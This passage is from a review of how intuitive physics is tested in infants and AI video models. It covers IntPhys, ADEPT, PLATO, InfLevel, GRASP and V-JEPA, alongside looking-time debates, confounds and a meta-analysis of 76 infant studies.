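where E is the error for a video. If the error were just one amount for the beginning plus another for the ending, D would be zero. D is above zero only if some endings are harder to predict after the wrong beginning.

Bogartz and colleagues used the same subtraction to estimate surprise in their crossed experiment, but they also had to allow for infants' preferences for novel or familiar events. IntPhys needs no such allowance, because a network whose weights stay fixed during the test gives a video the same score every time, without habituation or order effects.

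Riochet and colleagues also varied the difficulty. The change happens behind a screen or in full view, the scene contains one to three objects, and the objects stand still, pass one screen or pass two. In the two-screen videos, an object may vanish behind one screen and return behind the other, so comparing the start with the end doesn't reveal the change. These combinations give 18 scenarios. For each of the three parts, they rendered 3,600 test videos with random shapes, textures, paths and camera positions.

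The videos in which the change happens in full view are less well controlled. They are still balanced frame by frame, but an object that pops into existence causes an abrupt jump between two neighboring frames, which never happens in the possible videos. A model can detect this jump with only a moment's memory. Only the videos with a hidden change test object permanence in the sense that Piaget and Baillargeon debated.

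### Relative and absolute scores

IntPhys reports two error rates. The relative error rate is the share of sets in which the possible videos have a lower total plausibility than the impossible ones. The absolute error rate ignores the sets and pools all the videos:

absolute error = 1 − AUC

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen possible video gets a higher plausibility score than a randomly chosen impossible one. Guessing gives an error of 50% on both measures.

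The absolute score is much harder to do well on. The model with memory in the table has a relative error of zero, because 1.13 is below 1.17. But if we compare each possible video with each impossible one, it gets only two of the four comparisons right. The 2→2 video has a higher error than either impossible video because it contains more balls. To do well on the absolute score, a model has to tell whether a video is impossible or merely complicated, as a person must when watching a single video.

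The first models tested, from around 2019, did badly. Riochet and colleagues trained two networks to predict where objects and screens would be, after finding that networks predicting raw pixels lost track of small objects. On object permanence, the better network had a relative error of 9% when the change was visible and 49% when it was hidden. It predicted only five frames ahead, or a third of a second, which was usually less time than the screen stayed up. Predicting 35 frames ahead, which should have helped, gave an error of 52% for hidden changes.

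The IntPhys study also asked 540 people online to rate single videos for plausibility. Their absolute error rate for object permanence was 18% when the change was visible and 30% when it was hidden. For hidden changes in continuity, it was 47%, which is close to guessing. These adults understood object permanence, but they were probably not paying close enough attention to several moving objects. A model could fail for a similar reason, so a low score on IntPhys is not good evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

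These results are now outdated. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes the original test as saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

### ADEPT and the rotating screen as a test for machines

One objection to early machine tests was that their training videos resembled the test too closely. A model that had watched a red screen flatten a blue cube in training might do well on a yellow screen without having learned much about solidity. Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, therefore trained on a few kinds of object moving without colliding, and tested only on new objects in eight scenarios from infant studies. Two of the scenarios copy the 1985 rotating-screen experiment. Each impossible scene has one to three control scenes. For example, when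 an object vanishes behind a screen, one control shows the object staying there, and in another it was never there.

Their model, ADEPT, turns each image into a list of objects, treating each as either a thin slab or a rounded blob. It passes the list to a physics engine, which is simulation software with built-in laws of motion. The engine maintains many estimates of where the objects are, including hidden ones. Surprise at each moment is the negative logarithm of the probability ADEPT assigned to what it then observed, and a video's score is its highest surprise value. ADEPT was the only model tested that did better than chance in all eight scenarios, and it did about as well as people. Smith and colleagues supplied the physics, so this result shows that a system with object-based physics can detect violations in video, but not that a system can learn such physics from video.

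### PLATO and what its makers supplied

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, set out to show that a model could learn intuitive physics. Their Physical Concepts test videos cover five concepts, with 5,000 sets of four videos each. Like Riochet and colleagues, they built the impossible videos by splicing together parts of possible ones. But they made every splice at a frame that both possible videos share, so each pair of neighboring frames appears equally often in possible and impossible videos. This removes the abrupt jumps that remain in IntPhys's visible condition. As a check, they replaced the trained predictor with one that repeats the current frame as its prediction, and found no bias toward either kind of video.

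Such strict balancing can change what a set tests. In the solidity set, one impossible video shows a tall block sinking through the bottom of a container. To balance it, the other impossible video shows a short block stopping too high in an empty container, which violates gravity instead of solidity. In the set on whether objects keep their shape and color, objects swap positions behind a curtain. A viewer could conclude that they moved rather than changed shape or color.

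The model, PLATO, describes each object with 16 numbers and learns to predict how those numbers will change, taking into account how the objects affect each other. Piloto and colleagues compared it with a "flat" model that describes the whole scene with a single set of numbers, as many as PLATO uses for all its objects combined.

| Concept | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89.1% | 70.5% |
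| Inertia (bouncing in the right direction) | 72.7% | 69.4% |
| Solidity | 71.9% | 50.3% |
| Object persistence | 67.8% | 50.9% |
| Unchanging shape and color | 65.6% | 49.3% |

PLATO had a lot of help identifying and tracking objects. For every frame, in both training and testing, its makers supplied masks marking exactly which pixels belonged to which object. They kept the masks in the same order throughout a video, so when a ball went behind a pillar and came out again, the order showed that it was the same ball. Riochet and colleagues also provided masks, but shuffled them in every frame because they considered matching objects across frames to be part of the object-permanence problem.

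The masks alone don't explain PLATO's scores. When Piloto and colleagues left the part that predicts motion untrained, accuracy was 50.4%, even with the same masks. A version without recurrence, the mechanism that carries information from one step to the next, did poorly on the concepts in which objects are hidden for long periods. PLATO therefore learned something about how objects behave over time, but its input was already divided into lasting objects. Whether infants have to learn to make that division is a large part of what psychologists want to know. These results suggest that a model can learn some regularities of physics from video if someone else finds and tracks the objects.

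How much experience PLATO needed also depends on what counts as experience. Its accuracy was about 75% after the part that predicts motion had trained on 50,000 videos, or 28 hours, but the part that describes objects had already trained on images from all 300,000 videos.

PLATO was also tested on three of ADEPT's scenarios without further training and scored between 77% and 97%. This is good evidence that it could generalize to new objects, including a rotating screen. For two of the three scenarios, however, it needed hand-written rules to put the masks in a consistent order.

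### InfLevel and GRASP

*Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* (Weihs, Yuile and colleagues, including Baillargeon, 2022) introduced InfLevel, which uses filmed objects instead of computer graphics. The paper tests ten kinds of video network on continuity, solidity and gravity. Garrido and colleagues say that the two videos in a pair differ only in the violation and the lighting. InfLevel also requires more memory than IntPhys. In the gravity and solidity tests, an earlier clip shows what a container is like, such as whether a cup has a bottom. Without information from that clip, a model can't identify which later event is impossible.

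*Is AI smarter than an infant?*, a blog post from Ai2, the research institute behind InfLevel, says that infants can reason correctly about many physical events by 4.5 months. This presents Baillargeon's side of the dispute as settled. If her critics were right, the videos would still be a useful test of whether a model can tell the two events apart, but there would be less reason to call a good score "infant-level".

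*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) evaluates multimodal models on 16 tests covering eight concepts, with 128 plausible and 128 implausible rendered videos each. The model sees one video and answers yes or no to a question such as whether the path of a ball is plausible. Because half the videos are plausible, a model that always answers yes scores 50%, and two of the model families tested said yes to nearly everything on an easier set of questions. On the physics questions, every model scored at or below 50%, while people averaged about 80%.

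GRASP's most useful addition is that easier set of questions, which asked about colors, shapes and directions of motion. One version of a model called Video-LLaMA scored 49.6% on yes-or-no questions about a ball's color but 93.2% when asked to name the color, so its yes-or-no score understated its ability. None of the models could reliably name the direction in which a ball rolled. The best score was 26.6% with four options, which is close to chance, so the models could hardly have judged whether the ball's path was plausible. The 2023 result shows that those models failed at tasks that required no physical reasoning, and it provides very little evidence about the much stronger models that exist now.

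### What untrained networks can reveal

Untrained networks should score about 50% on perfectly matched videos. Garrido and colleagues tested 20 untrained networks, and the results show how close each test comes to this.

| Test | Concept | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 51.4% | 1.0 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 51.2% | 1.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 51.7% | 1.2 |
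| InfLevel | Object permanence | 52.5% | 3.5 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 54.1% | 5.9 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 54.3% | 4.2 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 55.0% | 5.0 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 55.3% | 4.3 |
| GRASP | Support | 58.4% | 10.5 |

The standard deviations of the networks' scores are as informative as the averages. If each of the 60 IntPhys pairs for a concept were a separate coin toss, the standard deviation would be about 6.5 points, but it is about 1. Balanced sets would produce this, because a network that finds one ending harder than the other gets one pair right and its partner wrong, like the forgetful model above. On GRASP's 128 support pairs, coin tossing would give a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, but the actual figure is 10.5. A given network must therefore tend to get many of these pairs right or wrong together, which suggests that they all share the same irrelevant difference.

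Garrido and colleagues point out that GRASP's designers meant the videos to be judged one at a time, so they had less reason to match plausible and implausible videos closely. If, for example, an unsupported object fell in every plausible video and hovered in every implausible one, the amount of motion would separate the two kinds, and even a random network's error can vary with motion.

Some of the excess over 50% may also come from how Garrido and colleagues scored the networks. For each concept in GRASP, they tried several context lengths (the number of earlier frames a network uses for its prediction) and kept the best result. The best of several noisy scores will usually be above 50% even if the videos are perfectly matched. They scored all models this way, so it doesn't obviously favor the trained ones. On IntPhys, they used a method that doesn't require choosing a context length.

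Running a test on an untrained network can reveal mistakes in the test's design. Garrido and colleagues relabeled InfLevel's gravity and solidity videos as if every cup had a bottom, so that models no longer needed the earlier clip. Trained models improved a lot, but so did untrained ones. In the gravity videos now labeled impossible, the object fell through the cup and bounced on the table, while in the possible ones nothing happened after the drop, so the impossible videos were harder to predict. Without the untrained baseline, the improvement could have been mistaken for an understanding of gravity.

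However, an untrained network's score near 50% does not rule out confounds that only a trained network can detect. In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod note that an object that teleports also breaks low-level regularities of natural video. A trained network may have learned that patches of color usually move smoothly, which would be enough to raise its error when an object teleports. An untrained network has not learned this, so it would score about 50% whether or not the test had this flaw.

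For the same reason, subtracting the baseline from a trained model's score doesn't measure how much physics the model has learned. A trained V-JEPA got 98% of GRASP's support pairs right, about 40 points more than the untrained networks. That gap must come from training, but training could have taught the model about support or made it better at using whatever difference the untrained networks were already picking up.

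A more demanding comparison is with a model trained on the same videos but lacking the ability in question. The flat model compared with PLATO comes close. It scored about 70% on continuity and inertia without representing objects separately, although the repeated-frame check had found no bias in the videos. PLATO's 72.7% on inertia was only about three points higher, so it is weak evidence that tracking objects made a difference there. The evidence is much stronger for solidity and object persistence, where the flat model scored at chance.

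## The proposal to abandon looking-time evidence and a pooled test of 76 studies

The dispute over the rotating screen concerned one experiment, but some psychologists object to inferring knowledge from looking time at all. If they are right, many of the infant findings that AI researchers measure their models against are unreliable.

Haith (1998), in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition?*, warned about "rich interpretation", or explaining an infant's behavior by concepts and reasoning when simpler processes might be enough. Haith argued that researchers should first rule out every possible perceptual explanation. This is very hard, because one can attribute almost any result to a preference for either novelty or familiarity.

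An experiment can refute a particular perceptual explanation, but no experiment can rule out all of them. Margoni and colleagues concede that refuting one or two may leave dozens more. They reply that the list is only this long because it includes explanations with far-fetched assumptions. One such explanation concerns the tall toy rabbit that failed to appear in a screen's high window. Bogartz, Shinskey and Speaker suggested in 1997 that infants watch the rabbit's face and take in only the thin strip of screen at that height. With the tall rabbit, the strip includes part of the window and so looks new. But the window was about seven times larger than the rabbit's face. On this account, infants watching the short rabbit would have to miss the window completely, even while the rabbit was hidden and there was nothing else to look at.

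This is a good reply to a contrived explanation. It doesn't help against simple ones, such as a preference for more motion.

### Paulus's case for giving up the method

In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) goes further than Haith and answers "not anymore". One reason is that the method needs many assumptions. If newborns look longer at their mother than at a stranger, we only have to assume that looking reflects attention. Habituation experiments add assumptions about memory. Violation-of-expectation experiments also assume that infants follow a complicated scene, attend to the part that matters and find the same things familiar or new as the researcher does.

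Researchers can check some of the added assumptions separately, which weakens that premise. For example, eye trackers, which Paulus recommends as a more precise tool, record whether infants looked at the relevant object at the relevant time. The added assumptions are therefore a weak reason to abandon the method, though they do justify more checks.

Another objection is that the method infers surprise from longer looking and knowledge from surprise, and both inferences are uncertain. People also stare out of fear, desire or disgust, and they can know something without being surprised. To refute this objection, researchers would need to show that infants behave in other ways that surprise would explain and fear or liking would not.

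Paulus also points to a computer model by Schöner and Thelen (2006), which reproduced the results of the 1985 and 1987 rotating-screen experiments, including the puzzling order effects, using only processes that build up and suppress activity. The model shows that looking times like these can arise without any concept of an object, but not that they arose that way in infants, especially since a modeler can adjust its parameters to fit known results.

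Results that depend on physical relations between events would count against such a model. Margoni and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which 11-month-olds saw a medium-sized cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track. Infants who then saw a small cylinder knock the bug to the end looked longer than infants who saw a large one do so. When the medium cylinder had instead knocked the bug to the end, the size of the next cylinder made no difference to how long infants looked. An account without physical knowledge would have to explain why the distance in the first event changed how infants responded to size in the second.

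Paulus's last objection is about validation. Psychologists developed intelligence tests because they saw people behave intelligently in daily life, but nobody sees infants reasoning about false beliefs or social rank. Some older children also fail search tasks that require knowledge infants supposedly have. Defenders of looking-time evidence can always say that the search tasks were too demanding, and Paulus asks how anyone could then prove them wrong.

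This objection is stronger for social knowledge than for physics, since infants start searching for hidden toys within months of the ages in dispute. But the worry about excuses for failed experiments applies to both. Margoni and colleagues list many reasons why infants might fail despite having the knowledge, including too few early trials, too many early trials, tiredness and stress. Researchers have tested some of these. In one experiment, infants of six and a half months saw four trials with a container wide enough for a ball, then failed to react when the ball seemed to fit into a similar container that was too narrow. They did react when the earlier trials had no container. Without a proper test like this of the proposed excuse, a failed experiment should count against the claim that infants have the knowledge.

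### Whether the cortex controls an infant's eyes

Paulus compares infants, as looking-time studies portray them, to patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little except their eyes. In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) question whether a young infant's cortex controls even the eyes.

Researchers who credit infants with adult-like knowledge often assume that it resides in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Knowledge there can show in behavior only if the cortex influences movement. Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex only begins to influence movement at about three to six months of age. Until then, the brainstem produces the infant's movements. Either the brainstem also produces what looks like knowledge, which would make that knowledge different in kind from an adult's,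 or the movements are not reliable signs of knowledge.

Much of their evidence comes from other animals. In kittens younger than 60 days, electrical stimulation of the motor cortex causes movement at only 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67% by 81 to 90 days. In humans, a stroke around birth causes no immediate paralysis, and its disabling effects usually appear at six months or later. The visual cortex doesn't seem to develop the connections it needs to influence gaze through other cortical areas until after four months.

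Evidence that the cortex guides eye movements earlier than Blumberg and Adolph claim would refute their central premise. They say that researchers still need to date the change to cortical control more precisely, by combining methods that show where and when the brain is active. They accept that their argument is weaker for older infants, and that claims that are extraordinary for newborns might be quite ordinary for one-year-olds. The infants in the rotating-screen experiments were tested during the period of change.

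However, if a five-month-old looks longer at an impossible event than at a well-matched possible one, some part of its brain is responding to the difference. That part may be more capable than researchers assume. For example, neurons in the midbrain and even the retina respond to the angle of a line, though some researchers in the 1980s thought newborns needed the visual cortex to distinguish lines at different angles. Blumberg and Adolph's argument therefore mainly challenges the claim that infants and adults have the same kind of knowledge. Liu, Raz and colleagues disputed their argument in a reply, *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults* (2023).

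### Other signs of surprise

Stahl and Kibbe, in *Great expectations* (2022), reply directly to Paulus. They say that critics usually take one experiment at a time and propose a different perceptual explanation for each, while ignoring how consistent the results are across tasks. They also argue that looking time agrees with other measures. Margoni and colleagues make the same case, with examples that include these:

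| Measure | Age | Violation | Response compared with the expected event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | 6 months | A person spoons food onto someone's hand, although the mouth is within reach | Wider pupils |
| Brain activity | 7 months | One object appears where there should be two | Stronger signal of a type linked to error detection in adults |
| Choosing what to watch again | 8 months | A woman ignores a crying baby | More infants choose it |
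| Exploration | 11 months | A toy passes through an obstacle or stays up without support | More time spent exploring the toy |

The exploration result, from a 2015 study by Stahl and Feigenson, is the best answer to Paulus's complaint about staring. Infants were more likely to bang a toy that had passed through an obstacle, and more likely to drop one that had hung in midair. In a later study, infants lost their extra interest in the toy after the experimenters showed them an opening in the obstacle. Fear or liking would not easily explain either finding.

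But 11-month-olds are older than the infants in dispute, and even Piaget accepted that infants that age search for hidden objects. Both pupil studies that Margoni and colleagues cite concern people's actions, and the pupil study of hidden objects described earlier found no response at 10 months. The brain-activity study analyzed only infants who had looked longer at the wrong number of objects, so it can show that those infants also had a brain response, but not that the two measures agree across all infants.

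Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, compared two measures in the same infants. They habituated 20 six-month-olds to a video of a hand placing a toy behind a screen, which then dropped to reveal the toy. Half the infants then saw an ordinary change, in which the hand brought in a different toy and that toy appeared when the screen dropped. The others saw an impossible switch, in which the hand brought in the usual toy but a different one appeared. Looking time rose in both groups and did not differ between them, but infants looked toward the parent more often after the impossible switch (1.88 looks on average) than after the ordinary change (1.1).

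Dunn and Bremner conclude that social looking is a specific measure of violated expectations and that looking time is not. The second conclusion is easier to accept, at least for this task. Infants in the ordinary condition had already seen the new toy in the hand, but those in the switch condition first saw it when the screen dropped, which is when the observers began counting looks. The extra looks toward the parent may therefore have been a reaction to the sudden sight of a new toy. The average of 1.88 looks on one trial is also odd, because each group had ten infants and ten whole numbers cannot average 1.88, although eight could.

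*Amazed or Amused*, a larger, preregistered study published in *Developmental Science* in May 2026, tested 88 six-month-olds at home. Each infant saw two physically impossible events and matching ordinary ones, six times each. The person presenting the events was either fully visible or had their face and body hidden. Infants looked at the impossible events more often, but not for longer, and were more likely to reach toward them. Their heart rates also differed between the two kinds of event. Infants looked longer when the presenter was visible, whether or not the event was possible.

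Infants rarely smiled. At first they smiled most at impossible events performed by a visible presenter, but with repetition they came to smile most at that presenter's ordinary events. The reaching result matters most because it extends the evidence of active responses down to six months, but it doesn't rule out that infants simply found the impossible displays more attractive. Total looking time alone would have suggested that infants didn't notice the violations, so conclusions can depend heavily on the choice of measure.

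### Two difference scores

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested two general complaints about the method: that the effect is noise from small samples, and that infants are only reacting to what looks new. They screened 2,798 records and kept 76 studies, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. The studies came from 33 papers, five of them unpublished.

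They defined two scores from three consecutive trials:

violation effect = L(unexpected) − L(expected)

perceptual-novelty effect = L(expected) − L(last habituation)

L is how long an infant looked, and the last trial before the test could be either a habituation or a familiarization trial. The expected event looked new but broke no rule. For example, infants who had watched a ball roll along one platform might then see it roll along another. An infant who looked for 6 seconds during the last habituation trial, 8 at the expected event and 10 at the unexpected one would score 2 seconds on both measures.

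| | Violation effect | Perceptual-novelty effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in looking | 2.13 seconds | 1.70 seconds |
| Standardized effect (95% interval) | 0.290 (0.208 to 0.372) | 0.239 (0.109 to 0.369) |
| Studies with an effect above zero | 62 of 76 | 49 of 76 |
| Corrected for publication bias, trim-and-fill | 0.166 (0.075 to 0.257) | No correction |
| Corrected for publication bias, selection model | 0.228 (0.100 to 0.357) | No correction |

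A standardized effect is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so an effect of 0.290 means a difference of a bit under a third of a standard deviation. The two effects did not differ reliably in size.

Publication bias could inflate the violation effect, because researchers and journals may be less willing to publish studies that don't find the effect. In one test, less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which is a warning sign of such bias. Another test found no bias. Kunin and colleagues corrected for possible bias in two ways. Trim-and-fill estimates which studies are missing and adds them back, while a selection model estimates how much a result's significance affects its chance of publication. The effect stayed above zero after either correction.

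The complaint about noise therefore fails for this set of studies as a whole. But the effect is small, and the studies averaged only 25 infants each, so any single study could easily miss or exaggerate it. Large replications across many laboratories would better show which individual findings hold up.

The two effects varied with different features of the studies. The perceptual-novelty effect was about 4.6 seconds larger in studies that habituated infants than in those that showed a fixed number of trials, while the violation effect differed by only 0.2 seconds between the two designs. The violation effect was smaller in studies of older infants, but the perceptual-novelty effect did not change reliably with age.

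Individual infants showed a similar pattern. Among 603 infants who had seen a fixed number of early trials, those whose looking had fallen by at least half had a larger perceptual-novelty effect than the rest, but about the same violation effect. Kunin and colleagues consider these individual differences their strongest evidence that the two effects are separate.

### Whether the separate effect is conceptual

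Part of this pattern follows from how the scores are calculated. Habituation trials stop when looking is low, and the perceptual-novelty effect subtracts looking time on the last of those trials. If an infant's looking varies randomly around 10 seconds and the trials happen to stop after a few 6-second looks, the next look will still average about 10 seconds. This gives a perceptual-novelty effect of 4 seconds even if the infant has no interest in novelty. The violation effect leaves out the habituation trial, so it averages zero. The same problem arises when researchers sort infants by whether their looking fell.

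The lack of a link between habituation and the violation effect is more informative. If infants look longer at impossible events because they haven't finished learning a familiar motion, then infants who haven't habituated should show a larger violation effect. Among the 603 infants, the difference between those who had habituated and those who hadn't was under 1%. The violation effect was also about the same size whether the unexpected event looked more familiar than the expected one or the two were equally new. These results count against familiarity as a general explanation of the method's findings.

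The 76 studies don't settle the rotating-screen dispute, because they include neither the 1985 and 1987 experiments nor the critics' experiments. Kunin and colleagues say their search found several papers reporting familiarity effects, including those by Bogartz and colleagues and by Schilling, but that these lacked the numbers needed for both scores.

The evidence does suggest that more than one process affects looking. Calling one of them conceptual takes a further argument. We can write the violation effect as

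L(unexpected) − L(expected) = V + (A₁ − A₂)

where V is the effect of a broken expectation, and A₁ and A₂ are how attractive the unexpected and expected events are to look at for any other reason. If infants simply enjoy the sight of a ball hanging in midair, A₁ is larger than A₂. That preference need not depend on habituation, so it could produce the same pattern of predictors with V at zero. The analysis is good evidence against the idea that one response to novelty explains everything, but it's much weaker evidence against other low-level confounds.

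Control conditions without a violation address this problem more directly. Kunin and colleagues collected 31 such conditions, with 595 infants, but left them out of the main analysis and reported them in a supplement. Comparing the violation effect in these controls with the effect when there is a real violation would give more evidence about infants' concepts than the predictors do.

Age differences don't settle the question either. A smaller effect in older infants would count against the idea that the effect simply grows with physical knowledge, but researchers may have given older infants subtler violations. Kunin and colleagues make this point and say they can't conclude that the effect declines with age.

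The pooled test is also of limited use for questions about physical reasoning. Judging by the studies' labels and the papers' titles, 63 of the 76 studies tested expectations about agents, such as whether a person will keep reaching for the same toy. Only 10 tested expectations about objects, and 3 are unclear. Those 10 include studies of liquids, slopes and self-propelled objects, so few concern hidden objects.

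The analysis found no reliable difference between studies of agents and studies of objects, but it included so few object studies that it had little chance of finding one. Its estimates imply a violation effect of about 0.31 for agents and 0.19 for objects, before any correction for publication bias, but the true gap could be zero or twice that size. The pooled result is therefore much stronger evidence about how infants respond to people's actions than about intuitive physics.

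Kunin and colleagues also suggest that computational models of the infant mind should treat perceptual novelty and broken expectations as separate signals. Surprise scores in AI tests usually combine the two in a single prediction error, so a high score does not show which one caused it.

### Adults watching the infants' events

Brain imaging is another way to look for low-level confounds. For *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, researchers scanned 32 adults watching videos based on infant experiments, including some from the set that Smith and colleagues made to test ADEPT. In the physical violations, objects passed through each other or abruptly appeared and disappeared. In the psychological ones, an agent suddenly changed its goal or took a needlessly long route.

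Two regions that process early vision and motion responded about equally to expected and unexpected videos. Regions involved in effortful attention responded more to unexpected videos, for both physical and psychological events. A region linked to physical reasoning on the left side of the brain responded more to unexpected physical events but not to unexpected psychological ones. The matching region on the right did not show this pattern.

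The researchers take the equal responses in the visual regions as evidence against low-level explanations. In the motion region, the data rule out a difference as large as those in the attention regions, but the estimate for the primary visual cortex is too uncertain to rule one out. The physics result is also fairly fragile because it comes from the first two of four scanning runs. The response to violations had faded by the third, though the researchers had planned for this before collecting the data.

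Adults already know that objects are solid, so the study can't show why a five-month-old looks longer. It does show that videos like these can produce a brain response specific to physics in people who have that knowledge. Testing infants the same way would be difficult because the researchers located each adult's physics and attention regions with separate tasks that required following instructions and pressing buttons.

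## The claim that V-JEPA understands intuitive physics, and the later tests

PLATO learned some physics from videos in which its makers had marked out every object. In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reported that V-JEPA did very well on IntPhys after training on ordinary videos without such markings. They concluded that it understood intuitive physics. The IntPhys result has held up, but later tests have made it much less clear how far that understanding extends.

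### Learning by filling in hidden parts

V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture) trains on 16-frame clips that last about three seconds. The training program divides each clip into patches 16 pixels square and two frames deep. It hides large blocks of the picture for the whole clip, so the model can't fill them in by copying from a neighboring frame.

Three networks take part. A context encoder turns the visible patches into a representation. A target encoder processes the full clip, which gives the correct representation of the hidden patches. A predictor then tries to produce that representation from the visible part alone. Training reduces the error

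‖predictor(context encoder(visible part)) − target encoder(hidden part)‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers.

The model could meet this objective without learning anything if its encoders gave every video the same representation, because the predictor would then always be right. To prevent this collapse, V-JEPA moves the target encoder's weights slightly toward the context encoder's after each training step, instead of training the target encoder directly. The predictor's targets therefore come from an encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of the context encoder's past weights.

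Predicting representations instead of pixels lets the encoder discard unpredictable detail, such as the exact flutter of leaves, and keep what is predictable. Garrido and colleagues suspected that it would keep information about the location and motion of objects.

To measure surprise, the researchers gave the model the first few frames of a test video and treated the later frames as the hidden part. V-JEPA had not trained on this task, because its training hid regions of the picture rather than future frames. When they retrained it with the last quarter of each clip hidden as well, its IntPhys scores got slightly worse. Hiding patches at random lowered scores by only about 5 points. The result therefore doesn't depend on the model being trained to forecast or on one particular way of hiding parts of the video.

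### The scores and the claim about innate knowledge

The flagship V-JEPA model, trained on about two million videos, had a higher error for the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, 66% of GRASP pairs and 62% of InfLevel pairs. The 95% confidence intervals were all within 3 points of these scores. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal models did little better than untrained networks.

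The IntPhys figure came from a public set with only 60 pairs for each property, but Garrido and colleagues also ran the model on the private test set, which has 3,600 videos for each property. Its error rate on matched videos was below 0.3% for all three properties. Its error rates were much higher on videos judged one at a time, at 19% for object permanence, 22% for shape constancy and 30% for continuity. The online participants in the original IntPhys study had error rates of 24%, 26% and 38% respectively.

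These single-video scores used the largest prediction error in each video. With the average prediction error, which worked best for pairs, the error rate for object permanence doubled to 38%. The largest prediction error is better at picking out one strange moment in an unfamiliar scene, but no single surprise score produced all the good results.

Garrido and colleagues trained five smaller versions of the model on instructional videos and compared them with 20 untrained networks to see which properties the model had learned.

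| Test | Property | Trained average | Gain over untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 35.1 points |
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 34.3 points |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 32.0 points |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 39.7 points |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 19.6 points |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 16.6 points |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 10.0 points |
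| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 7.7 points |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1% | 19.6 points |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on color constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. It failed the InfLevel tests because they require the model to remember an earlier clip, and V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time. For the GRASP failures, Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

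According to the core knowledge hypothesis, people have specialized systems for representing objects, numbers, space and agents, which are innate or develop very early. Garrido and colleagues argue that V-JEPA challenges the idea that such systems must be built in, because the model acquired an understanding of physics through a general learning method.

This is a reasonable claim about what is possible for a machine in the case of object permanence and continuity, since V-JEPA had neither a physics engine like ADEPT's nor object masks like PLATO's. But V-JEPA showed no significant gain on solidity in either benchmark that included it. Solidity is among the best-known examples of core knowledge, and half of what the rotating-screen experiment was meant to test. Someone who believes that solidity has to be built in could cite the same results.

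The finding is also weak evidence about how infants learn. One version of V-JEPA scored above 70% on every IntPhys property after training on only 128 hours of unique video, but it went through those hours roughly 2,000 times. That is equivalent to about 30 years of video, far more than an infant has seen. The kind of video also mattered, since a model trained only on short clips of people moving and handling things scored close to chance.

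### Choosing the context length

On GRASP and InfLevel, Garrido and colleagues tried five context lengths for each property and reported the best score.

We can estimate how much this helps a model that knows nothing. If it guesses on 128 pairs, the number in each GRASP test, its score has a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The best of five independent guesses is on average 1.16 standard deviations above 50%, or about 55%. Untrained networks averaged between 54.1% and 55.3% on four of the GRASP properties in the table, so selection could explain much of their excess over 50%. (The five tries share the same videos and weights, so they aren't really independent, and the true effect is probably smaller.)

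The trained models had the same advantage, so their gain over untrained networks is more informative than their raw score. Selection also can't explain the 98% score on IntPhys, because there Garrido and colleagues used the smallest error across all context lengths at each starting frame, and the same rule worked on the much larger private set.

The V-JEPA researchers themselves raise the main objection that nobody tells an infant which property an experiment is testing. When they fixed the context at two frames for every property and benchmark, V-JEPA's scores dropped somewhat but stayed above chance. Context length affected scores most on GRASP, including those of untrained networks.

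They defend this choice by saying they wanted to know whether the model has the information it needs to solve the task. This relies on the distinction between competence and performance, and infant researchers do something similar when they adjust the number of early trials to suit the infants' age. The aim is legitimate, but the GRASP and InfLevel scores are a best case, because a system that had to watch a scene without knowing what might go wrong would have to use one setting for everything.

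### Text answers and prediction errors

The comparison with multimodal models is weaker. Garrido and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro which of two videos was impossible, so these models had to keep the videos apart, compare them and name one. V-JEPA didn't have to do any of this, because it processed each video separately and the researchers compared its prediction errors.

The models also received video at different frame rates. On IntPhys, V-JEPA got 7.5 frames per second and Qwen2-VL got 3. On InfLevel, V-JEPA got 6, Qwen2-VL 1.5 and Gemini 1. At one frame per second, an object that vanishes between frames is hard to distinguish from one that rolled away.

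Garrido and colleagues tried shuffling the order of the videos, writing more detailed prompts and asking for step-by-step reasoning, but none of these helped. The results support the claim that these two models couldn't answer this question, but not that training on text is a worse way to learn physics than predicting video.

VideoMAEv2 is a fairer comparison, because Garrido and colleagues could measure its surprise the same way as V-JEPA's. But it was the only pixel-predicting model they tested, and it had trained on different data. They accept that other pixel-predicting and language models might succeed, and another predictor did so within months.

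### IntPhys 2

Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (June 2025) presented V-JEPA 2, a successor trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot data, the model could plan a robot arm's movements well enough to pick up and place unfamiliar objects 65 to 80% of the time. Meta released a harder physics test the same day and reported that current video models, including its own, scored at or close to chance on it.

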